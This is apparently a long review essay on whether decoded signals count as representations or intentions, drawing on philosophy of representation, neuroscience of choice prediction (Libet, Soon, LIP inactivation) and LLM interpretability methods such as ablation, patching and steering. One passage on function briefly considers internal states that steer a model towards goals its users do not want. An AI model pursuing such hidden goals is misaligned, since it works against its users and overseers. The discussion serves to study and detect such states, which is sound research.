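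To test whether the system uses the information, a researcher ablates it and checks whether the system gets worse at its task. This is difficult because nobody knows how the later layers read the information. Harding treats probes as proxies for the ways these layers might read it. After a proper ablation, every successful probe of a plausible kind should predict the property with less confidence, while the outputs of probes for other properties should stay nearly the same. In practice, researchers can train several probes and treat them as a sample.

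Both requirements guard against wrong conclusions about whether the model uses a property. If some probes can still read the property after an ablation, later layers may be able to read it too, so unchanged behaviour doesn't show that the model doesn't use it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that an attempt to remove one piece of information from a layer left it almost perfectly decodable, and draws no conclusion about whether the model used it. An ablation can also damage something else, which can make the model seem to use a property that it doesn't. Suppose the language model BERT has to choose between "wave" and "waves" in "The man with the children … at us". Removing information about singular and plural might also scramble BERT's analysis of which noun is the subject. Its choice would then get worse even if it had not been using the information about singular and plural.

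To test for misrepresentation, the researcher corrects a state and checks whether performance improves. Suppose BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and the researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activation until the probes classify the word as a noun, again without changing other properties. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, it had misrepresented the word. If the activations had carried no information about parts of speech, there would have been no representation to correct.

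Real experiments can only approximate these interventions, so on Harding's view representation is a matter of degree. The test for error is also hard to apply to intentions. "Waltzes" is a noun regardless of what BERT does, so the researcher has a correct answer to aim for. If the property is the word a model will write, there is no answer until the model has written it, and changing the state may change the answer. The researcher also has to know what such a state was supposed to achieve before saying that it has failed.

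### Where content and error come from

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the physical or computational state that represents something, from its content, which is what that state represents. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a forum post by a philosopher, points out that interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for both. A probe can help locate a vehicle, but the researcher chooses the probe's label, and something other than that choice has to make the label correct.

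A state can misrepresent its cause, so it can't simply represent whatever causes it. Suppose a passing fly causes activity in a frog's brain that makes the frog snap, and a small black pellet can cause the same activity. If the activity represented whatever caused it, it would represent "fly or pellet", and the frog could never be wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), teleosemantic theories respond by tying what a state represents to its function. If the activity helped ancestral frogs survive by carrying information about flies, then carrying that information is its function, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake.

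Language models have no ancestors in this sense, but training can play a similar role. If training preserved an internal state because it carried information about some property, the state has the function of representing that property. But developers train a model in several stages with different objectives. Harding notes that this makes it unclear which process fixes the function, and whether learning from examples in the prompt also counts.

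*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a proposal for a 2026 philosophy conference, instead bases a system's function on how people use it. If people use a chatbot to answer factual questions, its function is to answer them correctly, whatever it was trained to do. A component's function is whatever it does that contributes to this purpose, even if nobody knows the component exists. For example, ancient Roman concrete resists seawater because it contains minerals that form tiny plates. On this view, forming the plates is the minerals' function, even though the Romans didn't know about them. A component misrepresents something if its function is to carry information about that thing and it fails to do so. The argument for this view is that interpretability researchers usually want to explain how a model performs the tasks people use it for now.

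The two accounts can disagree about the same activations. Suppose a chatbot repeats a popular misconception because a state inside it tracks what people usually write. If training preserved the state for predicting text, the state may have worked perfectly. If its function is to help answer factual questions, it has failed. No probe could settle which description is right, because the difference lies outside the model. The choice of account also matters for hidden goals. A state that steers a model towards something its users do not want contributes nothing to their purposes, so it would have no deployment function. It could still have a function from training, if training rewarded behaviour that the state produced. Anyone worried about unwanted goals therefore has a reason to keep training history in the account.

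A third approach explains what a system represents by its structure. A map represents a town partly because the distances on the map mirror the distances in the town. Similarly, cells for neighbouring places in a rat's hippocampus tend to be active together, and some models of navigation use this pattern to find a short route. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) discusses comparable findings in language models. Activations for the names of similar colours tend to lie close together, and activations for historical events vary along a direction that matches the order of the events in time.

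Williams warns that such correspondences are easy to find, because almost any structure mirrors some other structure under some mapping. The match may be a coincidence or a by-product of a match with something else. For example, the way people write about events may mirror their order, and the model may rely only on the patterns in the writing. A correspondence supports a claim of representation if the system uses it and its accuracy explains why the system succeeds. Inaccuracies can then explain the system's mistakes, as when a rat takes wrong turns because its internal map is wrong.

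### Describing and directing

All these examples concern states that describe something. Zina Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, asks what makes a directive state a representation. Many things inside a body shape what it does without representing anything. When a motor neuron in the spinal cord fires, a muscle contracts, but saying that the neuron represents the command "contract" explains nothing further. Ward calls such a state a trigger.

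Her answer is that a directive state represents an outcome if it can help bring about that outcome through different behaviours, depending on the circumstances. Someone who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner may go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden. The intention explains why they would end up with the ingredient in all these situations. Similarly, a state in the brain's premotor cortex may produce a grasp with different fingers and arm movements. It is enough that the state could do this if an obstacle were in the way, even if it never has to. Its contribution also has to be specific, so that small changes in the state produce corresponding changes in the outcome. Some states in the cerebellum help people keep their balance while throwing a ball, but they do not represent throwing because they help with nearly everything else as well.

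The theory depends on what counts as a different behaviour. A heart can beat 80 or 90 times a minute, and if those count as different ways of circulating blood, the heart would seem to represent circulation. Zina Ward suggests that the purpose of the explanation might determine which differences matter, or that two behaviours differ only if the part of the system that responds to the state treats them differently. She admits that both replies need more work. Language models raise the same problem. A model might write "accountant" as one token or two, and it would be strange if that difference alone turned a trigger into a representation.

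Some theorists of signalling hold what seems to be the opposite view, that a signal is more directive the more rigidly it is tied to one response. Ward replies that they assume the signal represents something and ask only what kind of content it has. If their criterion were used to decide whether something is a representation at all, the heart's contractions would count as instructions to the blood. She concedes that her own criterion would rule out many of the directive representations that neuroscientists now report. It is also stricter than the minimal reading of Williams's directive function, which requires only that a state help cause what it represents. A pattern that only makes one token more likely would meet that requirement and still be a trigger.

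### Why prediction cannot tell a forecast from an aim

Suppose a probe finds a signal that precedes the word "accountant" 95 per cent of the time. The signal may reflect a prediction that the word will appear, based on how similar texts usually continue, or an aim to produce it. Either would yield the same 95 per cent, and a more accurate probe or an earlier signal would not distinguish them. Similarly, in Anscombe's example, a shopper's list of what to buy and a detective's list of what the shopper buys match the contents of the basket equally well.

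Ablation can show that the signal helps produce the word, but a descriptive state, such as a belief, can have that effect too. Someone who believes it is raining takes an umbrella, and changing her belief changes what she takes. *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes a signal that failed even this weaker test. In Gemma, a probe could decode whether a gain or loss in a gambling task had been realised, but steering the model along the probe's direction did not reliably change the risks it took.

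A single state may also be both a forecast and an aim, since the text a language model predicts becomes the text it writes. The philosopher Ruth Millikan calls representations that both describe and direct "pushmi-pullyu" representations, and Zina Ward's distinction allows for them. A decoded signal could be such a representation.

Researchers can learn more by disturbing the model's output than from another successful prediction. Suppose a model has read "Someone who handles financial records is", the signal for "accountant" is active, and a researcher forces the next word to be "a". If the signal is a forecast, it should now shift towards "bookkeeper", whereas if it is an aim, it should persist and the model should reach "accountant" another way, such as by writing "a chartered accountant". A good forecast might also predict that phrase, so the researcher would also have to remove the signal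 in some runs, keep the text the same, and check whether the model stops writing the phrase.

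## What did brain research learn from predicting choices in advance?

Neuroscientists were arguing over whether an early signal counts as an intention long before anyone trained a probe on a language model. In 1983, the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet and his co-workers reported that brain activity linked to a voluntary movement begins before the person is aware of wanting to move. In 2008, another group predicted which of two buttons people would press several seconds before they thought they had decided. Both groups concluded that the brain begins to prepare a decision unconsciously. Critics have since proposed several other explanations, and researchers have tested many of them.

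### Libet's clock

Libet's volunteers watched a fast-moving clock and flexed a wrist whenever they felt the urge. After each movement, they reported where the clock hand had been when they first felt the urge. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's electrical activity throughout (electroencephalography, or EEG). The researchers lined up many recordings at the moment of movement and averaged them. The average showed a slow build-up of negative voltage over brain areas involved in movement. Neuroscientists call this build-up the readiness potential.

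*Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility* (Shepherd, 2015) reports that in Libet's experiments the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, but people reported the urge to move only about 200 milliseconds before it. Libet and his co-workers took this 350-millisecond gap to mean that the brain "decides" to start the movement, or at least prepares to, before the person knows about it.

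The philosopher Alfred Mele, whose arguments Shepherd summarises, replies that an urge is not a decision. Someone who feels an urge to flex can still decide whether to act on it. Studies of reaction times suggest that 200 milliseconds is long enough for an intention to form and start the movement.

It is also unclear what the readiness potential measures. *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* (Guggisberg and Mottaz, 2013) reviews evidence that similar potentials appear when people expect something to happen, and before they decide not to move. In one experiment, the potential started building at least 600 milliseconds before participants could know when to move or which hand to use. Libet's instructions may also have affected his timings, because the potential starts earlier when people have to pay attention to their decisions.

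A more specific measure compares the two sides of the brain, since each side controls the opposite hand. Patrick Haggard and Martin Eimer let people choose which hand to move. The side controlling the chosen hand became more active than the other about 800 milliseconds before the movement, while people reported deciding about 350 milliseconds before it, which supports Libet. But Guggisberg and colleagues found no such gap when they measured fast electrical rhythms in the motor cortex of seven people. The two sides diverged about 194 milliseconds before the movement, and people reported their intentions about 255 milliseconds before it. Whether brain activity seems to come before the person's decision depends on which signal researchers treat as the brain's decision.

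### Predicting left or right

In 2008, Soon, Brass and colleagues used brain scans to look for signals of which movement a person would make (*Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*). Volunteers lay in a scanner, watched a letter that changed every half second, and pressed a button with their left or right index finger whenever they felt like it. They then reported when they had made the decision by picking out the letter that had been on the screen at that moment. They placed 88.6 per cent of their decisions within the last second before the press.

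The researchers trained linear classifiers on patterns of activity in small regions throughout the brain, at different times before and after the decision. In the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, the pattern predicted left or right 7 seconds before the reported decision. Because blood oxygen lags behind neural activity, they estimated the true lead at up to 10 seconds. *How Predictable are "Spontaneous Decisions" and "Hidden Intentions"?* (Lages and Jaworska, 2012) reports that the accuracy was 60 per cent, where guessing would give 50, and that the study excluded 24 of 36 volunteers for favouring one button too strongly, leaving 12.

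Bode, He and colleagues (*Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, 2011) repeated the experiment with a more powerful scanner, imaging only the frontopolar cortex. They scanned 12 people and analysed data from 11. Accuracy peaked at 57 per cent just before the reported decision, and the earliest successful prediction came about 7.5 seconds before it.

The 57 and 60 percent accuracies are for patterns of activity combined across multiple presses, not for single presses. The researchers divided each session into runs. For each run, they combined the activity before all the left presses into one pattern and the activity before all the right presses into another, and the classifier labeled these combined patterns. Combining presses reduces noise, so predictions of single presses would probably have been less accurate.

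Soon and colleagues concluded that unconscious brain activity had influenced each decision for up to 10 seconds before the person became aware of it. They suggested that the frontopolar cortex might make the decision, and that a region further back, the precuneus, might store it until it reaches awareness. *Decoding and predicting intentions* (2011), a review from the same group, suggests that a causal chain can begin outside awareness before people make up their minds. Bode and colleagues concede that their study cannot show that the frontopolar activity caused the choice. Showing that would require interfering with the activity, as researchers have done in monkeys by inactivating parts of the brain.

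### A bias or a decision

Mele and others argue that the early activity might reflect only a bias. A person who leans 60 to 40 towards the left button has not yet decided to press it. The classifier's accuracy cannot distinguish a bias from a decision, because a perfect measurement of that bias would predict only 60 per cent of presses, and a noisy scan of a firm decision could give the same result. Better instruments raise the accuracy. Guggisberg and Mottaz describe a study that recorded from single neurons and predicted the chosen hand with about 70 per cent accuracy, more than a second before people reported an intention.

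The way the pattern changes over time is better evidence. Bode and colleagues found that the patterns became more informative about the choice, and more similar from one moment to the next, as the reported decision approached. If the brain had already made a decision and was storing it, the pattern should have stayed much the same until the person became aware of it. They suggest that activity in the frontopolar cortex drifts towards a final pattern, and that a conscious decision occurs when it crosses a threshold. If so, the early pattern is better described as a bias, because the outcome is still open until the threshold is crossed. However, the 2008 study had found the opposite trend in one part of the frontopolar cortex, where the pattern was most informative at the earliest time point.

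The early signal has also been hard to find with EEG. In a conference abstract, Jeay Bizot (2023) reports that people's spontaneous choices of what to do were not predictable above chance until very close to the movement, even though preparatory activity began at least a second before it. This does not refute the earlier studies, because EEG may miss patterns that a scanner picks up. But it does show that the brain can be preparing to act before anyone can tell from the recording which action it will be.

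Guggisberg and Mottaz question whether the early stages are unconscious. They suggest that awareness of an intention builds up gradually and that people asked to name a single moment report only the end of the process. But none of the volunteers whom Bode and colleagues questioned after the scan recalled thinking about their decisions beforehand.

### What the last press predicts

People who try to choose at random switch between the options too often, so a classifier could predict the next press from the previous one without any brain data. To test this, Lages and Jaworska had 20 students do the 2008 task outside a scanner, making 32 presses each. They then trained a linear classifier to predict each press from the one before. Among the 12 students who met the 2008 study's selection rule, the classifier was right 61.6 per cent of the time, about as often as the one trained on brain scans.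 Among all the students except one, whose presses were too unbalanced to train on, accuracy was 55.4 per cent, not significantly better than chance. Some of the predictability therefore came from how the participants were selected.

The original researchers had tried to prevent bias by using equal numbers of left and right presses, but equal numbers do not make a sequence unpredictable. Lages, Boyle and Jaworska (2013), in *Flipping a coin in your head without monitoring outcomes?*, give an example from a later version of the task, in which people chose to add (A) or subtract (S):

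S, A, A, A, S, A, S, A, S, S

Each option appears five times. S follows A three times out of five, and A follows S three times out of four. Someone who always predicts a switch gets six of the nine transitions right. With an even chance of guessing the first choice, their expected accuracy is 65 per cent across all ten choices.

Members of the original group found the same habit in their own data. In *Sequential dependencies between trials in free choice tasks*, Allefeld, Soon and colleagues (2013) predicted the presses of the 12 people in the 2008 study from their previous presses with 64 per cent accuracy. A fair baseline for the brain scans is therefore higher than 50 per cent. Nobody can say exactly how much higher, because the scan figure comes from combined patterns and the behavioural figure from single presses.

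The previous press might also explain the brain signal itself. If activity from that press lingered in the frontopolar cortex, a classifier could pick it up and exploit the habit of switching. Soon, Allefeld and colleagues (2014), in *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices*, argue that the leftover activity would have to be remarkably clear. Treating all the figures as if they applied to single presses, suppose the classifier identifies the previous press with accuracy q, and people switch 64 per cent of the time. To predict the next press with 60 per cent accuracy, it would need

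0.64q + 0.36(1 − q) = 0.60,

which gives q ≈ 0.86. The signal should then reveal the previous press much better than the next one. When the researchers trained their classifiers to identify the previous press instead, they found no information about it.

This is good evidence against leftover activity, but Lages and Jaworska raise another possibility: the classifier may have detected whether the person was about to switch buttons or repeat the last press. A signal for switching need not contain any trace of which button came before. To rule this out, researchers would have to balance all four combinations of previous and next press, as Lages and Jaworska recommend. They also say that their own results are not enough to dismiss the findings from the scans.

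### Noise, a threshold and a constant push

The readiness potential has an alternative explanation too. The neuroscientist Aaron Schurger and his co-workers proposed that it reflects fluctuations in brain activity that cause a movement when they happen to cross a threshold. In their model, activity starts at zero and changes at each small step in time according to the rule

change in activity = constant push + random noise − leak × current activity.

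The constant push represents the demand to move at some point. The leak pulls activity back down, more strongly as activity rises. In the original version, the push is 0.11 and the leak rate is 0.5, so without noise the activity would level off at 0.22, where the two effects cancel out. The threshold for movement is 0.298, so the activity needs noise to reach it.

This model produces a readiness potential without any early decision. Researchers average EEG recordings backwards from each movement, which selects the stretches in which activity happened to reach the threshold. The average therefore rises before the movement even if no decision was made early. Similarly, the average height of a choppy river in the minutes before it spills over a wall would rise steadily towards the top of the wall, even if nothing had started the spills minutes earlier.

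On this account, the decision is the crossing of the threshold, shortly before the movement. In Libet's task, the 14 people analysed in Schurger (2018), *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, reported an urge to move about 142 milliseconds before moving. That fits a late decision much better than one made half a second earlier. The paper also uses the model to predict that people who wait longer before moving will report an earlier urge relative to the movement, and confirms this new prediction.

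In *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements* (2023), Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes accept that the model can explain the data but think people have exaggerated the role of noise. Haynes also co-wrote the 2008 study. When they simulated the model, 52.7 per cent of movements occurred in the first five seconds, while the constant push was still driving activity up. Noise alone could reproduce the shape of the readiness potential, but not how long people wait before moving. A model with no noise during the build-up can also fit the data, so the evidence for random fluctuations is indirect.

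Another objection is that participants formed the important intention when they agreed to take part. They had then already settled that they would press a button repeatedly, and left only the timing and the choice of hand open. In Bratman's terms, this is a partial plan. If so, the brain signals would concern how people fill in the plan's details, not whether they intend to act. The experiments cannot test this reading directly because everyone in them had agreed to the task, but the model does need a constant push towards movement to match people's behaviour.

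The noise account explains when people move but not which button they choose, and Shepherd points out that it does not apply to the scanner studies. It may not apply to more important choices either. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* cites experiments by Uri Maoz and others in which the readiness potential seemed to be absent when people made deliberate rather than arbitrary choices.

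### Interrupting people before they move

Researchers can interrupt people and ask whether they were already preparing to move, instead of asking them afterwards when they decided. Earlier studies of this kind found a readiness potential before the interruption when people said yes, but not when they said no. In *Probing for intentions*, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) suspected that some people who said yes had been too close to moving to stop.

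The researchers recruited 24 students and analysed the 20 who showed a clear readiness potential. The students waited about three seconds and then pressed a key whenever they wanted. On some trials, a tone sounded at a random time before they had moved, and they were supposed to stop at once and say whether they had been preparing to press. The researchers separated out trials on which the student pressed within 200 milliseconds of the tone.

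In the remaining trials, the readiness potential just before the tone was the same whether or not students reported preparing. The data were about 11 times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one. When the researchers added the failures to stop back to the "yes" answers, a build-up like the one in earlier studies appeared. A change in a brain rhythm over the motor cortex did accompany reports of preparation, but only shortly before the tone.

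The model that best matched these results combined noisy accumulation with reports based on whether activity kept rising just after the tone. The question may therefore have prompted people to check what their brains were doing. The study is strong evidence that the early readiness potential does not mark the start of a conscious intention. It is weaker evidence against an unconscious intention, since people would not be expected to be able to report one even if it existed.

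### The same intention in a different context

These experiments tested classifiers on the same simple choice, repeated many times. A person can intend to open a carton of milk at breakfast or in a supermarket, and if a classifier has identified that intention, one might expect it to work in both places. Uithol, Görgen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The effect of context and reason on the neural correlates of intentions*.

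The analysis used scans from 26 people. On each trial, volunteers saw a picture of a breakfast or supermarket scene and a sentence that gave them a reason either to open a box or to place it somewhere. For example, they might read that they had poured some milk and put the lid back on, which is a reason to put the milk away. They then looked at a blank screen for six seconds before choosing "open" or "place" on a response screen. The options swapped sides at random, so people could not prepare to use a particular hand, which the classifier might otherwise have relied on.

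A classifier trained on brain activity during the blank period distinguished the two intentions with 54.3 to 56.2 per cent accuracy, depending on the brain region, when the context and the reason were the same as in training. It still worked when only the reason changed. When only the context changed, accuracy fell to between 49.8 and 51.9 per cent, which was not significantly above chance in any region.

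The volunteers may still have had the same intention in both contexts. Accuracy was only a few points above chance to begin with, and a scanner can miss information that the brain represents, as the failure to decode face identity in macaques shows. The brain might also represent opening a carton at breakfast and opening one in a shop differently, even if people describe both with the same words. But a researcher who had tested the classifier only at breakfast could easily have claimed that it detected the intention to open things. The classifier's label has to be tested in new situations, just as a probe's label does.

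### How late a person can still stop

If the early signal is an intention, it should involve some commitment. One way to test this is to see how late people can still cancel a movement. *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes an experiment by Matthias Schultze-Kraft and co-workers in which people played a game against a computer. After a light turned green, they could press a foot button whenever they wanted, and they earned points if they pressed it before the light turned red. The computer had learned to recognise each player's readiness potential and turned the light red when it predicted a press.

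Players could often stop themselves even after the readiness potential had begun, until about 200 milliseconds before the movement, according to *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*. *Probing for Intentions: Why Clocks Do Not Provide the Only Measurement of Time* notes that an earlier experiment put this point of no return at about 130 milliseconds. The point probably varies from one movement to the next. In one sense, people can stop even later in the process. *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control* describes movements that people halted after their muscles had begun to activate.

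The start of the readiness potential does not commit the brain to moving. Shepherd describes a related case in which an experienced meditator noticed an urge to flex and then waited up to three seconds before flexing. A similar readiness potential came before the urge, which suggests the potential may have prepared the urge rather than a decision.

Whether people can stop a movement is still a poor test of whether they intend it. A driver who firmly intends to cross a junction will brake if the light turns red. Being impossible to stop doesn't make a movement more strongly intended either, since a sneeze can be unstoppable without being intended at all. Commitment only has to withstand trivial reasons to change course, so a better test would be to offer people a tiny or a large reward for pressing the other button and see which one changes their choice.

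The ability to stop an action does not show that a conscious decision is in control either. *There is no free won't* (2013) found that brain activity just before people had to choose whether to act at once or hold back already differed depending on what they went on to do. Early signals can also precede a decision to cancel, and it is equally unclear whether those signals are a decision, a bias or something else.

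In the 2008 study, a participant's previous button press predicted the next one with 64 per cent accuracy. That was as accurate as the brain signal, and the previous press was available about 20 seconds in advance, much earlier than anything the scanner detected. But pressing the left button is plainly not an intention to press the right one next, so the timing and accuracy of a brain signal cannot show that it is an intention.

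## How can one show that a decoded signal drives behaviour?

Experiments on monkeys can test whether a signal causes a choice, which the human scanner studies could not. The best-known dispute concerns the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a small region towards the back of the brain. Typically, a monkey watches a noisy moving pattern, judges which way it is moving, and answers by looking at one of two targets. Many LIP neurons fire more as the evidence for one target builds up. O'Connell, Shadlen and colleagues (2018) describe in *Bridging Neural and Computational Viewpoints on Perceptual Decision-Making* how the firing rises faster when the evidence is stronger and reaches about the same level just before the monkey answers. This is the pattern one would expect if a decision formed gradually and ended at a threshold.

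### Silencing a signal that predicts choices

*Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (Katz, Yates and colleagues, 2016) compared how closely the firing of neurons in LIP and the motion area MT followed the choices of two macaques. Given two trials with the same stimulus but opposite choices, a neuron's choice probability is how often its firing alone would be enough to tell which trial ended in which choice. Guessing would give 0.5. LIP neurons averaged 0.70 and MT neurons only 0.54.

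The researchers then injected muscimol, a drug that stops neurons from firing, and checked with electrodes that the neurons had stopped. Silencing MT in six sessions cut the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5 per cent. Silencing LIP in 21 sessions cut it by 3.7 per cent, which was not statistically significant. The monkeys apparently did not need LIP for the task, even though its activity predicted their choices better than MT's did.

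The LIP injections did affect a second task, in which the monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets. They chose the target on the side opposite the silenced area 8.88 per cent less often. Katz and colleagues also looked for signs that other areas had taken over LIP's role. Performance on the first task had not dropped, so there was no recovery to find within or across sessions. Placing both targets on the side that the silenced LIP normally handles made no clear difference.

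Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, still suspected compensation. They silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue and followed performance trial by trial. Two of their four monkeys judged motion, and the other two judged which of two flashes came first. They used muscimol in three monkeys and, in the fourth, another drug that silenced LIP neurons through a receptor introduced by a virus.

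In the first 100 trials after the silencing, all four monkeys chose the target on the affected side less often. In sessions with a clear bias, they initially got about 60 per cent of trials right when the correct target was on that side, against 80 to 100 per cent when it was on the other. The gap gradually shrank and had nearly closed by trial 500, even though the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys given muscimol, the initial bias also weakened from one session to the next. But the monkeys had recovered only on the task they had been practising. When the researchers offered two of them a treat on each side at the end of the experiment, both still strongly preferred the treat on the unaffected side.

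This may explain the earlier null result. Sessions in the 2016 study had a median of 409 trials, so averaging over a session would have diluted a bias that faded this quickly. Jeurissen and colleagues also suspect that the smaller injections missed many of the relevant neurons, which let the rest compensate sooner. Other experiments make compensation more plausible. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* (Fetsch, Odean and colleagues, 2018) found that suppressing part of MT biased monkeys' judgements only briefly. The review *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* describes scans taken after researchers silenced LIP on one side. When the monkeys still chose a target on the affected side, several areas in both halves of the brain were more active than before.

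A signal can predict choices well while contributing little to them. Removing a real cause can also have no measurable effect, a point Jeurissen and colleagues summarise as "causation does not imply necessity".

LIP's role is still unclear. Silencing it mainly biased the monkeys towards one side and had no consistent effect on how well they used the evidence, so LIP may influence attention or the value of each target. Its role also depends on how the monkey answers. Christopoulos, Kagan and Andersen (2018, *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions*) found that silencing LIP reduced free choices of the affected side by 23 to 36 per cent when monkeys answered with their eyes, but by only 11 to 12 per cent when they used a hand.

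### Separating the causal part of a signal

A single recording can mix signals that drive a choice with signals that merely accompany it. Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, tried to separate the two using data from four monkeys in 14 sessions. They studied MT and V4, a visual area that helps distinguish shapes. The drug muscimol stops neurons there from firing, but an electrode still picks up slower voltage changes, which largely reflect input from elsewhere. Neurons that aren't firing can't pass signals on, so a decision signal that remains under the drug cannot be influencing the choice through their output.

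The average choice probability for fluctuations of 70 to 150 cycles per second fell from 0.521 before the injection to 0.501 afterwards, no better than chance. For fluctuations of 30 to 70 cycles per second, it barely changed, from 0.526 to 0.521. Even slower fluctuations partly reflected whether the monkey had received a reward on the previous trial. Timing could not have separated these signals, because they appeared at about the same moment.

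The survival of the middle band is more informative than the loss of the fastest one. Rapid fluctuations closely follow local firing, so they would probably disappear with it even if the decision influenced the neurons rather than the reverse. The surviving signal may also matter elsewhere, since Hou and colleagues point out that feedback from a decision area can help complete the decision.

### What ablation, patching and steering can show

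Language models are easier to experiment on than monkeys. Researchers can run the same input twice, changing only one thing. Because the weights stay fixed, the model cannot learn to work around the damage between trials. The three main techniques support different conclusions.

Ablating a signal can show that the model relies on it for the inputs tested, provided the ablation leaves other information intact, as Harding requires. If the output stays the same, the model may not have used the signal, or another part of the model may have compensated for its loss.

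Patching shows where a difference between two runs lies. Suppose a researcher saves the activation at "is" in "Someone who treats teeth is" and copies it into the run on the sentence about financial records. If the model now writes "a dentist", that activation contained enough of the difference between the two sentences to change the answer. It might contain a plan to write "dentist", or just the information that the sentence is about teeth. Copying only the part of the activation that lies along one direction narrows down which information changed the answer.

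Steering can show that pushing a model's internal activations in some direction is enough to change its output, but not that the model normally uses that direction.

### When later layers make up for a loss

Neural networks compensate as well. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might encourage it to develop backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same effect for individual attention components in several models, although the repair was incomplete and varied a lot.

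It is tempting to imagine a backup that switches on when the main component fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the apparent backup was active all along. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They then varied the signal in these core neurons. On their scale, λ = 1 is the normal signal, λ = 0 is halfway between the values for a true statement and its false counterpart, and λ = −1 is the value for the opposite answer. Between 1 and −1, the contribution of a later component to the correct answer roughly followed a straight line:

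contribution = own part + γ × λ.

Suppose a component's own part is 0.5 and its γ is −1.5. Normally it contributes 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, so it works against the correct answer. When an ablation sets λ to 0, it contributes 0.5. The component follows the same rule in both cases, though the change can look like compensation for the ablation. If the ablation reduced support for the answer by 4 in other ways, this rise of 1.5 would leave a measured drop of only 2.5, and the researcher would underestimate the ablated signal's effect.

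Of the 81 later components that the core neurons could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these opposed the core signal. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a typical error of 9 per cent of each component's range. This is evidence against a sudden switch, though other smooth curves might fit as well. The experiments covered only true-or-false answers given in a single token, so compensation during longer writing may work differently.

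### When an edit opens an unused route

An intervention can also produce the expected answer through a mechanism the model never uses by itself. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested for this by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models answered as before. After each intervention, the researchers could switch the pathways off and see whether the answer depended on them.

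In one task, the model continued sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". The researchers used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that swapping activations along it changes the model's answer as intended. When the planted pathways drove individual neurons outside their usual range, 81 to 100 per cent of the successful swaps relied mainly on those pathways. The search had found a shortcut that was easier to use than the model's own mechanism. Even when the researchers kept the search from using the directions that carried the genuine signal, it sometimes succeeded, mostly through the planted pathways.

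Checking that the edited activation looks normal does not solve the problem. On the pronoun task, edits that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than edits that worked properly. Liu and Chen used a better check. They held later neurons within the ranges they have when the model gives the same answer without an edit, and measured how much support for the answer disappeared. This detected most of the edits that worked through the wrong pathway when individual neurons had left their usual ranges, but it often failed when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

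How often this happens in ordinary models is disputed. In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8 per cent of successes with standard interventions failed the check. But when the search could not use the main signal in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent of its successes at making verbs agree with their subjects looked suspicious. Neither figure is conclusive, because the check misses almost all subtler cases and later layers may compensate for the check.

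If an edit changes behaviour by an unusual route, that matters for the claim that the model normally uses the signal, though it may not matter to someone who only wants to control the model. An edit may also have effects that appear only in other contexts, so *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) recommends testing edits in several contexts.

### When the push is too strong

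A researcher who sets a signal to zero, thinking this removes it, can instead push the model strongly towards one answer. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 for a true statement and 3 for its false counterpart, so the neutral setting is the halfway point, 4. For the true statement, λ = v − 4, where v is the activation. Setting v to 0 gives λ = −4, which pushes the model towards "false" four times as hard as copying in the activation from the false statement would. For the false statement, setting v to 0 strengthens the correct answer.

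Ahmad and colleagues found that the relationship was no longer linear once the steering strength λ went beyond −1, so the effect of a large push may be a poor guide to how a model responds to ordinary variation. Strong steering can also activate unused pathways. Liu and Chen trained directions on models without planted pathways, then applied those directions at up to four times the normal size in models with planted pathways. On the pronoun task, many of the successes relied on pathways that had played no part in finding the direction.

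Gentler interventions can be much more informative. *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review of electrical stimulation in the visual brain, describes an experiment in which researchers applied weak currents to MT while monkeys judged the motion of a pattern. The monkeys could show low confidence by declining to answer and taking a small, certain reward. The current shifted their judgements without making them less confident overall, and their confidence changed almost as it would have if the pattern had moved differently. Because judgement and confidence changed together, the result suggests that the current acted through the monkeys' usual way of judging motion.

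### Matching a network to a simpler model

Researchers learn little about a signal's role by showing that it affects one output. Causal abstraction tests the more detailed claim that a network works like a simpler causal model whose steps people can understand. Researchers write down the simpler model, match its variables to parts of the network's activations, and change both in corresponding ways. If the outputs keep agreeing, the simpler model is supposed to describe what the network does.

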